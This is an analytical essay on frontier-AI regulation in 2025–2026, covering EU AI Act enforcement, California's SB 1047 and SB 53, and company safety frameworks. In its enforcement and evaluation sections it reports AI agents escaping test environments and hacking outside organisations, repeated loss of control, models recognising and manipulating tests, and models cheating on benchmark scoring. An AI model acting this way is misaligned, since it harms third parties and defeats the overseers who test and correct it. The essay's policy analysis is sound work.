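In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told reporters that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have external experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires testing, including attempts to make the model misbehave, but doesn't require outsiders to do it. The requirement for independent evaluators is in the Code, which allows exceptions, for example when a provider can't find a qualified evaluator. A developer who read only the Act would not know that the official in charge considered external testing compulsory.

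Harmonised technical standards are supposed to replace the Code eventually. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and the EU then formally recognises them. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to have met the duties it covers. No such standard for general-purpose models existed when the duties began. Until one does, providers may use the Code to show that they comply, but following it does not bring the same presumption.

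### What a signature changes

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code. Microsoft also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign. Meta's head of global affairs complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went well beyond the Act.

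Meta must still comply with Article 55 despite refusing the Code, because the Act binds every provider. Signing mainly changes how a company proves that it complies. The Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and may treat their commitments as a reason for a smaller fine. Other companies must explain their own methods and should expect more questions. The Code seems to be the standard for them too. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers either to have signed or to be complying with the Code's three chapters in another way. This makes the Code more useful for prediction than its voluntary status suggests. It also gives some support to Meta's complaint, since no legislature voted on the Code, yet it now shapes what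 officials demand from companies that rejected it.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Act's strict duties for high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies expected to meet these duties by following technical standards. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

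In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also cover general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. In November the Commission nevertheless proposed delaying the high-risk duties, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Parliament and member governments agreed, and the amendments took effect in late July 2026, days before the first of these duties would have begun. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, a delay of a year.

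The Commission argued that companies could not sensibly comply with duties before the technical standards for them were written. For example, a hospital supplier told to make its system "accurate" and "robust" could design and pay for a test, then learn a year later that the standard required a different one. Several governments had also not yet chosen authorities to enforce the rules. Critics in civil society replied that the delay rewarded lobbying and made people wait longer for protection from faulty systems that could deny them a job or a loan. Companies employ many of the experts who write the standards, so they have little reason to hurry if late standards can win them a postponement.

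The standards were late, so the delay was more than a favour to industry, but the Commission had other options. The Act lets it write substitute specifications when standards bodies miss a deadline. The general-purpose duties had also reached their starting date without standards, and the Commission enforced them on time because it had a code to offer instead, though the Code was more than two months late. The argument that duties cannot be followed without standards is therefore too strong, although producing something like the Code for every high-risk use, from exam marking to border control, would have been a lot of work.

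The Commission originally wanted the high-risk duties to begin some months after it declared the standards and other guidance ready, with the later dates as a backstop. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. This made the rules more predictable, because a company can plan for 2 December 2027 much more easily than for a decision officials might make at any time before then.

The Omnibus gave mixed evidence of how durable the Act's rules are. The duties on general-purpose models kept their dates, and the consolidated text shows no amendment to Article 51, even though the companies had asked for a pause there too. The package also added prohibitions. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual nude images began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or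 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. But legislators took about three years to pass the Act and only about eight months to postpone a central part of it. Fewer companies will believe the Commission the next time it insists on a date, because those that prepared for August 2026 spent money early and those that bet on a delay were right.

### Enforcement in the first four months

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. According to EUbusiness, models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office could only ask for cooperation until the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), officials can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for their own tests, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide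 annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher amount for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Mätzler dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak had already reported them on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026), so the earlier date is probably right. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the office. The other, on safety, asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Virkkunen confirmed that developers of some of the most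 advanced models had received the safety requests.

Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", which could easily mislead a company about its duty to answer. According to Mondaq, under the rules for AI systems that the office supervises, a company may ignore a "simple" request and risks a fine only if it replies with false information. But the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model for not answering at all. The requests were binding in that sense, though they imposed no safeguards and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

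In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Act was fully enforced and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Constantin in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

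It is unclear whether the Act applied to these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the exemption covers what happened. The Commission can point out that Article 55 expressly mentions risks from a model's development, and that under its guidelines a developer's obligations begin with the main training run. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). An intermediate reading brings a model under the Act once its developer starts using it internally, unless the developer built it solely for scientific research, but leaves earlier tests outside. The exemption made sense when a model could do no harm before release,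 but these models harmed other organisations during testing, and the Act has no provision written for that. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and it cannot do so until a case comes before it.

Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. Both companies had filed incident reports, she said, but officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. More paperwork would not fix this, because developers can only report serious incidents they notice. Uuk's newsletter reports that the new questions covered how many incidents had happened, which had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models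 were becoming harder to monitor.

In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January if the decision was delayed. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

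## California's move from a duty of care to a duty to disclose

California's lawmakers took up the question of how safe a model must be before its developer may release it, which the EU left largely to companies. State senator Scott Wiener wrote a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, instead requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. Newsom signed it in September 2025. Both bills mattered well beyond the state because, by Newsom's count, California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

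### SB 1047 and reasonable care

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations if that computing cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a new version of such a model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost over $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have set both computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation, which would have limited what the agency could do about drift. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost about $70 million, so the cost test already excluded models just above the computing threshold. Lowering that threshold would not have let the agency cover a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train.

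The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, if the model's conduct would be a crime when committed by a person. Other harms of similar gravity counted too. The bill did not define "mass casualties".

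Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to add appropriate safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. An outside auditor had to check compliance every year. The developer had to report a safety incident to the state attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or imminently threatened public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. The attorney general could also seek damages and a court order. For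 a model trained from scratch, the maximum penalty for a first violation started above $10 million.

A developer would have known before training whether the bill applied, and it could have written the protocol, hired the auditor and built the off switch. But it could not have known how much testing was enough, or how much remaining risk a court would call unreasonable.

American courts often judge reasonable care by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. In the usual modern form of a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a party is careless if it skips a precaution for which

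$$B < \Delta p \times L,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $L$ is the loss if the harm occurs, and $\Delta p$ is how much the precaution lowers the probability of that harm. Suppose that two more months of testing would cost a developer $10 million, and that the feared cyberattack would do $500 million of damage. Reasonable care then requires the extra testing if it lowers the chance of the attack by more than 2 percentage points. Nobody in 2024 could say whether two months of testing would lower it by five points or by a hundredth of a point.

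When courts lack such numbers, they tend to look at what others in the same trade do. The bill listed four considerations: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. But only a handful of companies were building such models, and their safety policies were about a year old. The bill also called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could match its rivals and still be held liable. In 1932, for example, a court held an American tugboat company liable for lacking working radios, although most of the trade did without them too.

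### The objections and the veto

Opponents complained that developers would have to answer for other people's crimes, like a carmaker held liable for getaway drivers. The bill did cover harm that a model "materially enabled", and it extended the developer's duties to copies that other people had combined with their own software. Supporters could reply that a developer was at fault only if it had failed to take reasonable care. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from combined software to which the model had not materially contributed. These limits mostly answer the carmaker comparison, but before every release a developer would still have faced the difficult task of predicting what strangers would do with its model.

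That difficulty is greatest for open models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run and alter them. The shutdown duty applied only to models that companies "directly control", as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) put it. Critics were therefore wrong to fear that it would make publishing weights impossible because nobody can switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. But the duty of care had no such limit, so the bill would have made it legally riskier to publish a dangerous model's weights than to keep them private. Supporters could fairly defend that result, since no developer can recall published weights. However, the bill's definition of a modified copy was muddled. Read literally, it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would have left out the cheap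 removal of safeguards, the main worry about open models. The drafters presumably meant to include copies fine-tuned for less than that and leave out the more expensive ones.

The governor objected mainly to using a model's size as a guide to its danger. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so the bill might give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing.

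Newsom objected that the bill covered both too little and too much, which is true of any threshold. His point about small models was sound, especially since the cost test was fixed, but it was a reason to widen the bill. His point about use fits a hiring program better than a model that can help design a pathogen, which is dangerous wherever it runs. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi replied that nobody can enforce restrictions on how people use such systems if developers may build them unsafely. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement released through the California State Senate.

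### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group of experts to recommend an approach, and Wiener's new bill drew on the group's report. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations* notes that earlier proposals would have included third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some AI. The final law has neither. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

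The enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but drops the cost test. Operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the threshold, as do those in the original training run. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

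Revenue is easy to check, but it measures a company's ability to afford compliance, not the danger of its models. A start-up that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing would not have to write a safety plan. SB 53 therefore addresses Newsom's objection about small developers no better than SB 1047 did. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risk in future, and suggested that a later law might deal with them.

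The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The damage threshold is twice that of SB 1047, but "more than 50 people" is much clearer than SB 1047's "mass casualties".

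Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside testers, and the risks of using its own models inside the company. It must review the framework every year and publish a summary of its risk assessments with every new model. It must also send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, normally every three months.

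### Enforcing a company's own promises

The legislature thus avoided the question of whether a release was reasonable, which nobody could answer in advance under SB 1047. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so the attorney general can compare what the company promised with what it did. Suppose a company promises to hold back any model that passes a certain hacking test more than one time in ten, and then releases one that passes three times in ten. The attorney general would have little left to prove, whereas under SB 1047 he would have had to convince a court, probably against rival experts, that the release was unreasonable.

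But the company also decides how much to promise. SB 53 requires the framework to describe the company's thresholds but doesn't set them. A competitor that had promised only to "consider" extra safeguards could release the same model lawfully. A clearer promise therefore carries a greater risk of a penalty, which gives every company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. A company may also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

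SB 1047 partly addressed the problem of vagueness. It also made developers publish a protocol, with redactions, but required them to write it objectively enough that a third party could "readily ascertain" whether they had followed it. SB 53 has no such requirement. Keeping it would have made the attorney general's job easier, and the legislature could have done so without bringing back the duty of care. The remaining checks are weaker. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith, and customers or journalists may notice a weak plan.

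Disclosure is a reasonable response to the specification problem when officials know less than companies do. Each company drafts its own detailed rules and can revise them far faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Outsiders can read what each company has promised to do, but they can't tell from the statute how much danger California will accept, because the legislature never decided that.

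The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. For a company that barely counts as large, that maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine for general-purpose models is always at least €15 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

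SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. SB 1047 would have protected employees generally, as well as some contractors and unpaid advisers. Under SB 53, an engineer who trains models but has no safety role must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

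### Which incidents a developer must report

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The deadlines are clear, but the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts once the harm has happened. The only other case is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

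The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much this definition leaves out. OpenAI's agents seem to have injured nobody, and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion, so only the clause on deception might apply. OpenAI was testing the agents at the time, so its lawyers could argue that the exception for tests applied. The state's lawyers could answer that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI itself. SB 1047's definition fit the attack much better. It included a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

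In both versions, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53 on this point. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security.

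### The first year in force

The major developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks before SB 53, as the legislature acknowledged in its findings. The law let the state penalise them for breaking their own rules. Within six weeks, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaching its safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI denied the accusation. The group could publicise the alleged breach but could not sue, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

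The public has had no official count of reported incidents during the year. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services is not due to start its annual anonymised summaries until 1 January 2027.

Attorney General Rob Bonta prepared to enforce the law before it took effect. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes his plan to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". In September 2026 he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and around the end of that month he subpoenaed OpenAI about a wider set of incidents, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

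California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it was testing, missed signs that its agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

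The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, both of which long predate AI. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total would be $200,000, a fifth of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement to every customer. The orders Bonta wants would probably matter more than the penalties. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he has asked a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

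Part of the case resembles enforcement of SB 53, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about them. The nuisance claim is closer to SB 1047. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and a San Francisco court may have to judge how carefully a company should test a model that can hack. SB 53's duties are in addition to those in other laws, so a developer that publishes a framework and follows it exactly could still lose on a nuisance claim like this one.

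## Company safety policies as if-then commitments

The safety frameworks that California requires large developers to publish and follow began as voluntary company policies. Most of them use if-then commitments, a form that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, helped develop in 2023 and explained in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain safeguards will be in place. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the release or stops further development until they are.

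Karnofsky's main example is a model that can coach a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. In his notes he suggests setting the threshold at about a 10 per cent chance of success, with the model's help, for a novice who has a college education, six months and $50,000 but no relevant expertise. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer must make sure that determined users reliably fail to get this help and that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal the model's weights. A developer that can't do this should not release the model or even store it. Somebody also has to test for the ability, and Karnofsky advises leaving a margin by requiring the safeguards once tests suggest that the model is close to the threshold.

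Part of the appeal was political. People who thought dangerous AI was imminent and people who thought it was a fantasy could support the same commitment, because the sceptics expected it to require little more than testing.

### From Seoul into legislation

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. Each would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and explain how it would stay below them, in the extreme case by not developing or deploying a model at all. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had joined by February 2025. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate". Some early frameworks were also incomplete as if-then commitments. Google DeepMind's first one listed dangerous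 abilities and possible safeguards but, as Karnofsky pointed out, did not match them, so a reader could not tell what the company would do when a model crossed a threshold.

Legislators then borrowed the idea. Anthropic (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice as rules that require developers to write frameworks for catastrophic risk. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, explains the appeal in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The policymakers he had dealt with cared a great deal about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, and a practice that companies already follow has passed that test. But he concedes that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. Anthropic now keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, so it can rewrite its better-known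 voluntary policy without necessarily changing the promises a state can enforce.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded on half of the listed tasks testing whether it could survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic told the British government that this promise was perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

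For ASL-3 the promise worked fairly well. The company needed filters that could stop people from tricking a model into helping with biological weapons, and this work touched many teams with other priorities. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to such tricks without something very like the policy. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. By then it had already revised several of the original terms, and it revised another that month, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026):

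| Date | Earlier term | New term | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Passing the autonomy tests triggers ASL-3 safeguards | Passing them triggers more testing and faster preparation | Abilities at that level don't need ASL-3 safeguards |
| March 2025 | Define the ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards are upgraded | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
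| May 2025 | ASL-3 security leaves out only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state | It leaves out all sophisticated insiders and all those controlled by a state | Few employees could steal a model, so they hardly affect the risk |

Each reason is plausible on its own, but all three changes made the commitment easier to meet, and two came within about two months of ASL-3 taking effect.

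Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits to keeping safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. The old policy was generally understood to require, at higher levels, protection of model weights from the best-resourced states, but this is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it says are public but not hard commitments, and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models.

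Anthropic would still delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Outsiders can rarely tell whether either condition holds, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information too.

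### The reasons for dropping it

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, so it could not use them to convince anyone else of the danger. Second, US federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company probably could not meet the requirements at the higher levels on its own. The research organisation RAND, for example, describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". If Anthropic stopped while others carried on, the company argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

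Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, adds a reason that matters more for governments. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause and badly damaged Anthropic, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but the threat of such damage gave the company's own assessors a reason not to find dangerous abilities.

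In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that other companies will weaken their policies without adding any transparency, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They also argue that a company that blames a lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation. Even so, they came to view the policy more favourably after a rather negative first reaction. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would break or explain away.

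People disagree about how firm the old promise was. Karnofsky calls the commitments "implied" and notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. He accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But in the 2023 policy, Anthropic explicitly committed to pause, and added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. Williams and Freund found only one exception in that version, for an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. A reader in 2023 could therefore reasonably have expected Anthropic to pause, but should have doubted it by 2025.

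The text kept changing after February. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July, about one every five weeks, so anyone who relies on the policy has to keep rereading it.

### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework. The first edition, from late 2023, graded models from low to critical in four areas of risk, including cyberattacks. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below, and continue developing it only if it scored high or below. Both limits applied to "post-mitigation" scores, given with the model's safeguards in place. A revision in April 2025 kept two levels, High and Critical. High ability requires sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical ability requires them during development as well. A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if, for example, it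 can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

In early August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It tightened controls on internal work with the model and paused any work that did not meet them. On 1 September it designated Astra its first model at the Critical level, and on 3 September it began releasing the model to selected customers, but gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities.

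Someone who had read the April 2025 framework beforehand could have predicted a good deal of this. OpenAI tracked hacking as one of the dangers, would make the judgement itself, and would put stricter controls on development after a Critical finding. The release would have been harder to predict. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards adequate for the Critical level, but did not say what those safeguards would be or how long that would take. OpenAI began the release two days after the designation, which fits the framework if OpenAI judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. The framework also let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, so a reader would have had to guess what rivals would do as well.

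A company can act when tests show that a model has an ability, or earlier, when the company "cannot rule out" that it does. Many months may separate the two points. OpenAI tightened its controls at the earlier point and designated the model over three weeks later. Anthropic had switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

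### Why it is hard to know that a model has crossed a threshold

The best test of Karnofsky's example would be to give novices the model and see whether they could build the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, but a tester could give them a harmless task of similar difficulty. Suppose that the tester wants to be 95 per cent confident that a novice's chance of success is below 10 per cent. If all $n$ participants fail, the tester needs

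$$0.9^n < 0.05,$$

which means at least 29 people. At $50,000 and six months each, that costs about $1.5 million and takes half a year. If one of them succeeds, the tester needs 46 people. A large developer can afford this easily, but it can't so easily spare the time. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of this general kind and found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

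Developers therefore rely on quick tests, such as difficult questions about biology. These tests are deliberately easier than making a weapon, so a model that fails them is presumably safe, but passing them doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly, so these tests no longer support a claim that the risk is low.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and Anthropic warns that future systems may be increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests. Repeating a test usually settles a doubtful result for an ordinary product, but it may only produce the same misleading answer if the model recognises the test. Anthropic also expects AI systems to do much of the research behind its risk assessments. It would then have to consider whether the model being assessed had tampered with the evidence.

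Then somebody has to score the results. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. Roughly, METR fits a curve in which the chance of success at a task of length $t$ is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b},$$

where $h$ is the horizon and $b$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half.

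Suppose that a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It cheats in 30 of them, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Of the other 70, it succeeds in 40 and fails in 30. The success rate is 40 per cent if the tester counts cheating as failure, 57 per cent (40 out of 70) if the tester discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 70 per cent if the tester counts cheating as success. If $b$ is 0.6 and the estimate uses only these tasks, the corresponding horizons are about 8, 26 and 66 hours. They differ so much because the curve is shallow, so a moderate change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot.

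METR met this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The same runs gave a horizon of 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours with the cheating runs left out, and over 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher figures mainly show that the model was beyond the range the test could measure reliably. If a law had set its trigger at 40 hours, a working week, the developer could have accurately cited the first figure to argue that the model fell below it, and the regulator could have accurately cited the second to argue that the model exceeded it.

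The right figure depends on the purpose of the threshold. Someone deciding whether to trust the model with a week of programming should count cheating as failure, because the model didn't do the work. But a model that cheats by breaking the scoring program has arguably demonstrated one of the skills a hacker needs, so a threshold for cyberattacks might sensibly count some of those runs as successes.

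### Could governments make such commitments?

Karnofsky hoped that governments would also publish if-then commitments, and that regulators would enforce them once companies had tried out the details. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. The campaign group ControlAI has gone further and drafted legal text. Its *UK ASI Security Bill* would define certain skills as precursors of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and let a minister add to the list. Under the bill, a system has a skill "independently" if the people involved only supply resources or access, or follow the system's instructions. This definition addresses how much human help a test can allow, but a tester would still need to know how often the system must succeed and what counts as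 success.

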